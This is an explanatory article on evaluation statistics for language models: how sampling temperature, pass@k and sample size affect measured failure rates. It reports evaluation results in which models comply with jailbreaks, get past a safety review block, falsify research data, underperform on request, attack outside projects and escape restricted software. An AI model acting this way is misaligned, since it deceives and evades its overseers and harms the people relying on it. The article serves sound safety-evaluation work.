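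In Larsen's study, the share of responses that fully complied with a harmful request, across the four smaller models, was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that responses at this temperature may have been less coherent and so less likely to answer the request. Another possible explanation is that a higher temperature makes a model comply more often with requests it usually refuses and less often with requests it usually grants. The average compliance rate can then fall while the number of requests with at least one harmful response rises. This would reconcile Larsen's result with the finding by Hajra and colleagues that, with 64 samples per request, more requests got an unsafe response as the temperature went up.

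The judge's own temperature matters too. One of Larsen's two judges, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1. It labeled the two responses differently in 0.44% of identical pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. A greedy judge would be more consistent, but it would also repeat its mistakes.

### Arguments for and against each setting

Greedy decoding needs only one response per prompt and gives fairly repeatable results, so it is good for checking whether an update has broken something. In Larsen's data for Llama 3.1 8B, one greedy response matched the majority label of five greedy responses 98.7% of the time, while a single response at T = 1 matched the majority label at that temperature 90.3% of the time. These figures measure how consistent each setting is with itself, not whether the test finds the failures that matter. A greedy test can't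 detect behaviors that appear only rarely when responses are sampled.

We could avoid the mismatch by deploying the model with greedy decoding as well. Sampling-space failures would then mostly disappear, but Joshi and colleagues warn that any exploit someone finds can be reproduced reliably.

Only the deployed temperature gives a realistic failure rate without further assumptions. But a product may run at several temperatures, because customers who build their own software on a model can often choose the temperature, and a developer can change the default after release. The overall failure rate is then the average over all settings, weighted by their share of traffic. A setting with little traffic can account for most of the failures. If 99% of responses came from T = 0.7 and 1% from T = 2, the 1% would produce about 86% of the failures for the harmful option in the first table, and an evaluation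 run only at T = 0.7 would miss them.

Testing at the deployed setting may also require millions of samples to find a failure when the temperature is low. But if the product runs at that temperature, the failure is just as rare for its users.

Sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation uses the probabilities the model computes. This makes it the natural choice for research on what training has done to the tail of the distribution, and it avoids an arbitrary choice of temperature. However, it may not match the settings of any product. Two models tested at T = 1 can also differ in their failure rates only because training left one with a much sharper distribution than the other.

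Higher temperatures are useful for finding rare failures. In the first table, 97 samples at T = 2 have the same chance of revealing the failure as 3,000 at T = 1. The main objection is that the extra failures may be nonsense, which judges can overcount or undercount. A text search for refusal phrases counts garbled text as a success for the attacker because it contains no refusal, while a judge that looks for usable help may mark as safe a response that would have been harmful had it stayed coherent. Nguyen and colleagues found incoherent responses at a temperature of 0.8, so the problem isn't limited to extreme settings.

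A failure found at a high temperature may also be practically impossible in the product. A tester with access to the model's logits can check by running the response back through the model and multiplying its token probabilities at the deployed settings. The result is the probability of that exact wording, which is only a lower bound on the probability of the behavior. If it is zero, truncation rules out that wording, but the model might still produce a similar response.

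A deployed system can also treat refusals differently from other responses. Howard and colleagues propose starting each response with greedy decoding. If the opening matches a known refusal, the system continues greedily and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the opening and samples at the high temperature. This reduced the shares in the last column of their table to between 1.5% and 11.9%. An evaluation of such a system has to include this step, because sampling the model without it at the same temperature would overstate the system's failure rate.

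### Does the best temperature depend on the number of attempts?

Early research on code generation found that low temperatures work best when a model gets one attempt and higher temperatures when it gets many. Later studies found the same pattern in other models and tasks, according to *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026).

The paper also points out that this can't happen on any single task. The temperature that gives the highest chance of success in one attempt also gives the highest chance of at least one success in any number of independent attempts. The best temperature changes only when we average over tasks that respond differently to it. Here is an invented pair of tasks:

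| | T = 0.2 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, one attempt | 95% | 80% |
| Hard task, one attempt | 0.01% | 3% |
| Average, one attempt | 47.5% | 41.5% |
| Average, 100 attempts | 50.5% | 97.6% |

With 100 attempts, the easy task will almost certainly succeed at either temperature, so the choice of temperature matters only for the hard task, which does better at the higher one. The paper proves that the best temperature never falls as the number of attempts increases, provided that raising the temperature helps tasks with lower success rates proportionally more and that average performance has a single peak as temperature varies.

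A search for failures works in much the same way, with a harmful response in place of a correct answer. A tester who can draw only one sample per request may find the most failures at a moderate temperature, while one who can draw thousands should probably use a higher one. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) also allows each attempt at a question to use a different temperature, and calls the relationship between temperature and performance on a question the question's "temperature profile". If requests have different profiles and the tester doesn't know them in advance, spreading the samples over several temperatures reduces the risk of missing a whole group of failures.

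### When the tester can't choose the temperature

Some providers fix the temperature or don't disclose it, and chatbot users usually can't change it. An outside tester can still measure the failure rate at the provider's current setting, which is often the most useful number, but can't run a greedy test or search for failures at a higher temperature. If the provider adjusts the setting, the failure rate may also change even though the model is the same.

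Samples alone don't reveal a hidden temperature. A model with logits of 5 and 3 at T = 0.5 gives the same probabilities as one with logits of 10 and 6 at T = 1. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a service rarely fails because of the model's training or because of a low temperature. The difference matters a great deal to a customer who plans to run the same model at another temperature, but not to someone who uses only that service.

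Reasoning models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and most of the important random choices probably happen there. Suppose the reasoning ends with a decision to comply with a harmful request in 1% of samples, and the final answer follows the decision 99.9% of the time. A tester who draws 1,000 complete samples should see about 11 harmful answers, while one who draws 1,000 answers from a single passage of reasoning that ended in a refusal should see about one. Testers should therefore generate new reasoning for each sample.

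Long reasoning also makes greedy decoding less repeatable. Fu and colleagues found similar variation per token in a reasoning model and three ordinary ones, and noted that shorter answers are likely to be less affected. If rounding changes one token in 2,000, about 10% of 200-token responses and 92% of 5,000-token responses will differ from the original.

Temperature's effect on refusals in reasoning models is less clear. Howard and colleagues switched reasoning off in the five models they tested that offer it. Reasoning adds more random draws, which could give a model more chances to go wrong, but the model might also notice and correct an early mistake before it answers.

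### Can a rate at one temperature be converted to another?

If one token with two options decides whether the model fails on a prompt, the failure rate at temperature T can be calculated exactly by raising the odds of failure at T = 1 to the power 1/T. An average failure rate across prompts isn't enough for this calculation, because the result depends on how the rate varies between prompts. Suppose a model has an average failure rate of 10^-3 at T = 1 because 1% of prompts fail in 10% of samples and the rest never fail. At T = 0.5, those prompts fail in 1.2% of samples, so the average is 1.2 × 10^-4. Applying the formula to the average would give 10^-6, which is about 120 times too low.

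At higher temperatures, the formula overestimates instead, as shown by Howard and colleagues' data for WildJailbreak, the largest of their three benchmarks. For Qwen3.5-9B, 3.5% of samples on refused prompts weren't coherent refusals at T = 1. The formula predicts 16% at T = 2, but the actual share was 7.0%. For Qwen3.8-27B, the share was 5.5% at T = 1, and the formula predicts 19% at T = 2, compared with an actual 16%. Differences between prompts would produce errors in this direction, and truncation may have added to them.

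A tester with full access to the logits can do better by sampling at T = 1 without truncation and weighting each response by the ratio of its probability at the new temperature to its probability at T = 1. This is a form of importance sampling, and in principle it gives the right average. But the weight of a response is a product over all its tokens, so with responses of several hundred tokens, a handful of samples may have nearly all the weight. The method works best when the two temperatures are close or the responses are short. For a large change in temperature, sampling again at the new setting will usually be more reliable.

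## How much capability does a single attempt miss?

A single attempt can miss nearly all of a capability that a user would find by trying many times. A model that succeeds at a task in 2% of its attempts will usually fail a single-attempt test, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The same arithmetic applies to rare failures, with a harmful response in place of a success.

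Pass@1 is the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. For a task with success probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the pass@k of a benchmark is the average of this over its tasks.

### Estimating pass@k from a set of attempts

Suppose a tester makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. The obvious way to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is to substitute c/n for the true success rate p in 1 − (1 − p)^k. This estimate is too low on average because (1 − p)^k is convex in p, so random errors in c/n raise the average estimate of the chance that all k attempts fail. If p is 1% and the tester makes 100 attempts, the average estimate of pass@100 is 47%, while the true value is 63%.

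We can avoid this bias by counting. Imagine choosing k of the n attempts at random. There are C(n, k) possible groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Only failures appear in C(n − c, k) of them, so the share of groups with at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Each group consists of k independent attempts, so it contains a success with probability pass@k, and the expected share of groups that contain a success is exactly pass@k. If fewer than k attempts failed, every group must contain a success and the estimate is 1. Yang (2026) notes in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that no unbiased estimator has lower variance.

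Take 10 successes in 200 attempts. The estimate of pass@1 is 10/200, or 5%. For pass@10, the chance that ten randomly chosen attempts all failed is

(190/200) × (189/199) × … × (181/191) ≈ 59%

so the estimate is about 41%. For pass@100, it is 99.9%.

The formula only works for k up to n, and when k equals n, the estimate can only be 0 or 1. If none of 200 attempts succeeds, the estimate is zero for every k. But the 95% upper limit on p is 1.5%, and a task with that success probability would have a pass@100 of 78%. Yang gives a similar warning about larger values of k. Tasks with success probabilities of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 will both usually show no successes after 256 attempts. With 4,096 attempts, the model has a 98% chance of solving the first task and a 4% chance of solving the second.

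### Why a benchmark's average isn't enough

The table shows three invented benchmarks with the same average success rate.

| Tasks in the benchmark | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed in 5% of attempts | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 4% always succeed, 50% succeed in 2% of attempts, the rest never succeed | 5% | 13% | 47% |
| 5% always succeed, the rest never succeed | 5% | 5% | 5% |

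Putting the average of 5% into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives the first row, no matter how success rates vary across tasks. Because (1 − p)^k is convex, that row is the highest possible for this average. The formula therefore overestimates pass@k when tasks differ in difficulty, and the table shows that the error can be very large.

The same formula worked for the chance of a failure in deployment because each query there drew a new prompt at random. Here all k attempts go to the same task, so a task the model can't solve stays unsolved however large k is. Readers can't calculate pass@k from a benchmark's pass@1 alone. They can do so only if the tester also publishes success counts for each task.

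### Where the power laws come from

Average results often follow a regular pattern as the number of attempts grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, start from two 2024 studies that found it. *Large Language Monkeys* gave models many attempts at math and coding problems, and *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* made many attempts to get past the safety training of frontier models. Both found that, for most models,

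−log(average pass@k) ≈ a k^(−b)

When pass@k is close to 1, its negative logarithm is almost equal to the share of tasks that remain unsolved, so that share falls as a power of k. Halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts if b is 0.5 and about ten times as many if b is 0.3.

This is puzzling because the chance of repeated failure on any single task falls much faster. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, or about e^(−kp) for small p, which falls exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this on individual tasks, using the earlier studies' data on 128 math problems and 159 harmful prompts.

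They explain the power law by how success probabilities vary between tasks. Suppose the density of those probabilities near zero is f(p) ≈ C p^(b−1), for some constant C. The average share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is then

∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp ≈ ∫ e^(−kp) C p^(b−1) dp

For large k, the factor e^(−kp) is tiny unless p is around 1/k or smaller. Only the density near zero matters, so we can integrate to infinity with little error. Substituting u = kp gives

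C k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where the gamma function Γ(b) is just a number once b is fixed. Many exponential declines at different speeds thus add up to a power law. After k attempts, the model has solved nearly all the tasks with p well above 1/k and very few of those with p well below it. The share of tasks below 1/k is (C/b) k^(−b), so the unsolved share shrinks at the same rate.

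If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1), so 1% of tasks remain unsolved after 99 attempts. The simple formula, with the average success rate of 50%, would give about 10^-30.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in k implies this kind of density near zero. One model in the jailbreaking data, Llama 3 8B, had no such tail. Every harmful prompt succeeded within the sampling budget, and average failure fell faster than any power law. If a model can never solve some of the tasks, the unsolved share instead levels off at the share of impossible tasks.

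A tester can use the distribution of success probabilities to predict pass@k at larger k. When Schaeffer and colleagues estimated b on synthetic data, fitting the distribution gave about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the pass@k curve. But the prediction depends on the shape of the distribution near zero, where there are few successes to fit.

In a harder test with real models, Yang used 256 attempts per problem to predict how five trained models would differ from the base model they were trained from at up to 4,096 attempts. All 45 measured differences fell within the 90% intervals. At 4,096 attempts, however, the intervals were about ten times as wide as the differences, and two of the five point predictions had the wrong sign.

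### Does reinforcement learning lower pass@k?

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes answers to math or coding problems, a program checks them, and training makes the correct answers more likely. This usually raises pass@1, but researchers disagree about its effect on pass@k when k is large.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on math, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the single-attempt success rate on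 the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce, but doesn't teach it to solve new problems.

An example shows how pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model picks one of two strategies at random for each attempt. Strategy A always solves 80% of the problems, strategy B always solves the other 20%, and neither solves the other's problems. If the base model picks A 70% of the time, its pass@1 is 62% and its pass@10 is 99%. If training raises the share of A to 99%, pass@1 rises to 79% but pass@10 falls to 82%, because the model rarely tries B. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which training pushes the success rate toward 100% on some problems and lowers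 it on others.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. The proof that the base model overtakes the trained model at large k also assumes that the hardest problems depend on strategies with below-average success. The results are about a mathematical model, with no new experiments on language models, and they don't apply if training finds one strategy that is at least as good as the others on every problem.

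*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for correct answers reached through bad reasoning. When the reasoning must also be correct, it finds that RLVR helps at every k. Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by reading the base model's responses to very hard problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, at least one response had correct reasoning. The same was true for five of six problems from a harder competition. These samples are small, but they suggest that lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole result.

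Another objection is that a falling average can hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had never solved in 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. Much of the loss came late in training. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When training used only problems on which the model had just failed all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

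*The Invisible Leash* (2025) is closer to Yue and colleagues' position. It finds that current training mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve and doesn't expand it. But it cites researchers who argue that RLVR can add a lot in areas where the base model had little training.

Training can make a rare correct answer disappear, even though in theory it should make every correct answer more likely, since correct answers get the higher reward. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points to the small number of attempts in each training step. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and training draws eight, there is a 92% chance that none is correct. Those eight attempts then give training little or no information about that problem, while updates from other problems keep changing the same parameters and can remove the rare correct answer by accident.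 The same shortage of examples also slows the removal of rare harmful responses.

Yang's measurements, the most careful so far, support a smaller effect than the early graphs suggested. Yang reanalyzed nine published pairs of base and trained models at their usual response-length limits. Only one pair showed a statistically supported switch from an early gain to a later loss, and that result was no longer statistically supported after a correction for testing several pairs.

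The results depended heavily on length limits, because a response that hits the limit before giving an answer counts as a failure. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of one base model's responses and 12% of its trained version's. This pair showed no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an unsupported one at 16,000 and a supported one at 32,000. Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems with the longest limit.

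| Trained model | Difference from base at 1 attempt | At 128 attempts | Supported crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

The losses came from very few problems. For each of the two smaller models, the crossover disappears without the 33 problems that the base model solved and the trained model never did. On these problems, the trained models typically repeated the same wrong answer. Training's effect on a given problem is hard to predict. The base model solved two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts each, but the trained model, ProRL, solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none.

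Yang also trained five models from one base model and measured them with up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 problems. The four models trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, and at 4,096 they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did. Only one of the four met Yang's strictest criterion for falling behind. The fifth model, which was trained on worked solutions, solved 24 more problems than the base model at 4,096 attempts.

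There is good evidence that after reinforcement learning, a model sometimes fails a few problems at large k that it could solve before, but the evidence doesn't support a general law. The measured losses in the new tests were also much smaller than the gains at one attempt. Evaluators can't assume from a higher pass@1 that the new model can still do everything the old one could. If a developer releases both the base model and the trained one, it makes sense to test both.

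### What a low score can hide

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. Suppose such a test has ten tasks and the model succeeds at each in 2% of attempts. With one attempt per task, the model has an 82% chance of failing all ten. A user who makes 100 attempts at every task can expect the model to succeed at least once on eight or nine of them.

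The right k depends on the threat. Someone who tests code on their own computer may be able to try thousands of times. An intruder whose first failure alerts the defenders may get only one attempt, and in that case pass@1 is the better measure. Money also limits k. At $300 an attempt, 100 attempts cost $30,000, which is too much for many individuals but not for a government.

A harmless example comes from mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped popularize. Epoch, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave the same version of Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and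 different agent setups, which brought its total to five solved problems.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Extra attempts explain only part of the rise from two to five. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra had solved problem 1 during the original run. Epoch had measured spending at an older model's prices because Astra's weren't yet public. At the real prices, the solution cost $405, so it didn't count.

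Every solution to the last three problems cost more than $300, so none would have counted under the original limit, however many times Epoch had repeated the run. Even with the larger budgets, Astra solved problems 548 and 571 only once in three attempts each, so a tester who made one attempt at each could easily have missed both.

These counts are too small to measure pass@1 for a single problem. One success in three attempts gives an exact 95% interval from 0.8% to 91%. Epoch also completed 172 attempts on 56 other problems, about three per problem, without a success. After three failures, the 95% upper limit on a problem's success probability is still 63%. Finding all five solutions took more than $220,000 of computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run.

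By October 29, 2026, two months later, the list of solved problems had grown to 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The list includes work by anyone, with or without AI, so it doesn't show what Astra could do with more attempts. It does show how quickly a score from one model on a fixed budget can become a poor guide to which problems can be solved.

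### Does pass@k count successes that nobody would recognize?

Pass@k gives full credit if at least one of k attempts succeeds, even if the user can't tell which one. Users usually lack the answer key that a benchmark's judge often has. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, random guessing has a pass@10 of about 94%, but it doesn't help a user find the right answer.

A user who can't recognize success and picks one response at random succeeds with probability p, the success rate of a single attempt, however many responses they collect. An imperfect check helps, but when correct responses are rare, most of the responses it accepts can still be wrong. If 1% of responses are correct and the check accepts 90% of the correct responses and 5% of the wrong ones, only about 15% of the accepted responses are correct.

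Choosing the most common answer works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. For the problems that Yang's trained models lost, a single wrong answer made up more than half of the responses. A majority vote would almost always choose that answer, even if a few responses were correct.

The objection is much weaker for tasks with a built-in check. An attacker can see whether an exploit gave access to the target system. In Epoch's test, the model writes its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check mathematical proofs. The checker accepts a submission only if it proves the exact statement in the benchmark, so a user could discard thousands of bad proofs without reading any of them.

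A user without such a check may also be able to try several answers in turn, as long as a failure takes little time or effort and carries little risk. That may not be possible with instructions for a biological weapon, because each trial could take weeks of laboratory work and attract attention. For these tasks, pass@k can greatly overstate the danger. Yue and colleagues use pass@k to measure which problems a model can solve given enough attempts, and don't claim that it measures practical usefulness.

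Recognition is irrelevant for harms that don't require anyone to choose an answer, such as an agent deleting a company's database.

When a user samples k responses and acts on one, pass@1 and pass@k give a useful range for the success rate. Pass@1 is the rate if the user picks at random, and pass@k is the rate if the user checks the responses perfectly. Evaluators who report both should also describe how the intended user would check a response and how much time or money each check would take.

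### More attempts or a better setup?

Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning change p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, while more attempts only increase k. If p is one in a million, 100 attempts have only a 0.01% chance of at least one success. If a new tool raises p to 1%, the same 100 attempts have a 63% chance. If a task requires running code and the model has no way to run it, p may be zero, and extra attempts are useless. A test with 1,000 attempts and poor tools can therefore underestimate what a skilled user could do.

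Single and repeated attempts are harder to distinguish when the model works as an agent. One attempt at an Erdős problem can last 72 hours, during which the model can try many ideas, test them in Lean and hand parts of the work to other agents. A single $600 attempt lets the model build on its earlier work, while splitting the money into two $300 attempts gives it a chance to escape a bad idea by starting again. Epoch varied both the budget and the agent setup in its extra attempts, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

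More elaborate tools don't always help. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their agent a library of mathematics papers and the ability to delegate work, although an earlier test on other open problems had found that neither improved accuracy over a basic agent. But a simple setting can change which model does better. Two trained models had beaten their base model at one attempt on coding problems, but when Yang lowered the response limit from 8,000 to 2,000 tokens, they fell behind it at every number of attempts up to 64.

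Fine-tuning makes the choice of k especially important. In Yang's controlled comparison, one of the reinforcement-learning models gained 23 percentage points at one attempt and the model that learned from worked solutions gained 12, but the latter was ahead at 4,096 attempts. A tester who fine-tunes a model to find out what a persistent user could do should therefore compare training methods at the number of attempts that user could make.

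## How many samples do published frontier evaluations take?

Published evaluations of frontier models use anywhere from ten runs to tens of thousands, and developers often report a percentage without the number of runs. Many of these percentages appear in system cards, the safety documents that developers release with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a useful example because it covers refusals, alignment, dangerous capabilities and long agent tasks, and includes results from outside testers.

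Four of those testers appear in the table. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research tests models for deception and sabotage, Irregular tests their hacking abilities, and Gray Swan builds automated attacks on them. "Not stated" means the card's text doesn't give the information.

| Test | Prompts or tasks | Runs | Setting | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing known jailbreaks (OpenAI) | Not stated | Not stated | Production safeguards off | Yes |
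| Resisting instructions hidden in outside content (Gray Swan) | 1,810 attacks | Up to 15 attempts per scenario | Safeguards on | Not stated |
| Accepting a blocked command (OpenAI) | Not stated | Not stated | Maximum reasoning effort | Not stated |
| Ignoring misleading hints (OpenAI) | 151 tasks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Simulated coding work for employees (OpenAI) | 54,218 tasks | 1 per task | Production agent software | Not stated |
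| Falsifying research data (Apollo) | 1 scenario | 10,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Attacking outside software projects (UK AISI) | Not stated | 499 and 500 in total | Simulated tools | Not stated |
| Underperforming on request (OpenAI) | 400 questions | 3 per question | Not stated | Yes |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (OpenAI) | 322 questions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
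| Reverse engineering software (OpenAI) | 262 binaries | 4 per binary | Not stated | Not stated |
| Exploiting known browser-engine bugs (OpenAI) | 41 bugs | 5 per bug | Several effort levels | Not stated |
| Breaking out of restricted software (OpenAI) | 22 targets | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Attacking real software and hardware (Irregular) | 226 challenges | Not stated | No internet access | Not stated |

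Most rows give the number of tasks, but many lack the number of runs per task. OpenAI describes its settings mainly by reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The test descriptions don't give a temperature, so a reader can't check whether the tests sampled from the same distribution as users do.

A published interval can sometimes reveal a missing count. For an observed rate p and an interval that extends a distance h on each side,

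n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²

GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, refused 59.0% of the jailbreaks about hacking, with an interval from 53.9% to 64.1%. The half-width h is 5.1 percentage points, about what we would expect from 360 independent prompts.

### What does a reported 0.0% mean?

A reported 0.0% means very little without the number of runs. OpenAI gives a misalignment rate of 0.00% for the 151 tasks with misleading hints. The 95% upper limit on that rate is 2.0%, although the two decimal places suggest a precision of one in 10,000. In the 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised no flags at its highest severity level. If the monitor catches every such case, the upper limit on their rate is 0.0055%, about 350 times lower than the limit for the tasks with misleading hints.

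The test with a blocked command involves Auto-review, a second model that checks certain commands from OpenAI's coding agent and blocks unsafe ones. Each run starts just after Auto-review has blocked a command. The tested model fails if it tries something similar again or looks for a way around the block. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs, while Astra never tried to get around the block.

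Reichherzer and colleagues cite this 0.0% as an example of how developers report rare failures. They also cite a 2025 study of scheming, in which one model showed no cheating of a certain kind in 2,800 runs. The upper limit on the rate of that cheating is 0.11%.

The card's text doesn't give the number of runs behind the Auto-review result, but we can work out a minimum. Sol exploited a gap in the Auto-review setup in 0.3% of its runs. A rate that rounds to 0.3% must be below 0.35%, and at least one run must have exploited the gap, so Sol had at least 1/0.0035, or 286, runs.

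OpenAI later ran a slightly updated version of the test, in which Sol failed in 7.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna in 4.3%. Each exploited the gap in 0.3%. These percentages fit 22, 13 and 1 out of 300, but they also fit multiples of 300 and some other totals, so 300 is only an informed guess. If Astra had 300 independent runs, its upper limit is about 1%.

Three hundred clean runs would be strong evidence that Astra improved on Sol's overall failure rate, because a model that still failed 5% of the time would have about a two in 10 million chance of that result. They would be much weaker evidence about the more serious behavior, because a model that still exploited the gap in an average of one run out of 300 would have a 37% chance of showing no cases.

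Another test put models in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software. Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of cases without OpenAI's confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user for approval, and in 0.3% of cases with it. Astra probably disrupts a service occasionally with or without the policy, and the runs without it happened to include no disruptions, or too few to show after rounding.

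The categories in that test also have different denominators. Astra made unauthorized transactions in 6.8% of cases without the policy, but its overall rate of misaligned outcomes was only 3.4%. One kind of failure can't be more common than all kinds combined, so OpenAI must have calculated the 6.8% from a smaller set of tasks. The total number of samples in the test would therefore not be enough to put an upper limit on the failure rate in each category.

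A large number of trials can overstate the evidence if the trials aren't independent. OpenAI tested whether malicious emails could trick its always-on agents, called dots, into unauthorized actions. No attack succeeded in 100 valid runs, each with 166 malicious emails among 500. If every malicious email were an independent trial, the 16,600 attacks would put an upper limit of 0.018% on the success rate. But all the emails in a run reach the same agent, so if one attack succeeds, the rest may too. Counting runs instead of emails gives a limit of 3%.

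Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note warning that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### How uncertain are the published results?

Agent tests with few runs leave a wide range of possible success rates. In April and May 2026, UK AISI reported that models had finished a 32-step simulated cyberattack in 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 attempts. The table gives exact 95% intervals for these results and for several in the OpenAI card, treating all runs as independent. Where the count is zero, it gives the one-sided upper limit.

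| Result | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attack finished, UK AISI in April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Attack finished, UK AISI in May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol falsifies data | 36 of 100 | 27% to 46% |
| Astra falsifies data | 17 of 10,000 | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| Astra falsifies data after an explanation of the harm | 0 of 20,000 | Below 0.015% |
| Astra attacks outside projects, no rule about the internet | 60 of 499 | 9% to 15% |
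| Astra attacks outside projects, internet more explicitly off limits | 2 of 500 | 0.05% to 1.4% |
| Astra breaks out of restricted software | 10 of 22 | 24% to 68% |
| Astra completes Irregular's "Elite" challenges | 0 of 7 | Below 35% |
| Dots misjudge a change in their task or permissions | 4 of 49 | 2% to 20% |

The success rate in UK AISI's results doubled from April to May, but a difference at least that large would occur about 37% of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 60% takes about 40 attempts for each. A tester who can't run that many could compare the number of steps completed in each attempt, since a run that fails at step 31 is much closer to success than one that fails at step 2.

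The intervals for the two results on outside projects are far apart, so telling Astra more explicitly that the internet was off limits clearly reduced the attacks. The observed rate fell by a factor of 30, but the size of the reduction is less certain because the second rate is based on only two cases.

Apollo's results show that a model that misbehaves less often needs a larger test. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, so 100 runs were plenty to find the problem and estimate its rate roughly. Astra falsified them in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

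All 10,000 runs used one scenario, so the narrow interval describes how often Astra falsifies data in that scenario and doesn't cover the variation between research tasks. Apollo also found that Astra voiced awareness that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at one effort setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo doesn't consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

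### How many runs are enough?

The number of samples depends on the claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, probably has no dangerous "coherent" goals, meaning goals that would drive its behavior consistently across a wide range of interactions. A small test can provide good evidence against goals that consistent. A model that misbehaved in half of all suitable situations would have only about a 0.1% chance of behaving well in ten of them in a row.

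Anthropic also counts intermittent goals as part of the risk of sabotage. If a model misbehaved once in 10,000 situations, 1,000 test runs would have about a 90% chance of showing no misbehavior. Anthropic rates the overall risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible", a rating that also takes monitoring and security into account. A reader can't convert that phrase into an upper limit on how often the model misbehaves.

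For an agent that succeeds about half the time on a single task, 25 independent runs estimate the success rate to within about 20 percentage points, 100 runs to within 10, and 400 to within 5. Repeats quickly become less useful for estimating a benchmark average. In an example from Miller's work on error bars, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Answering each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average by a third, and answering four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

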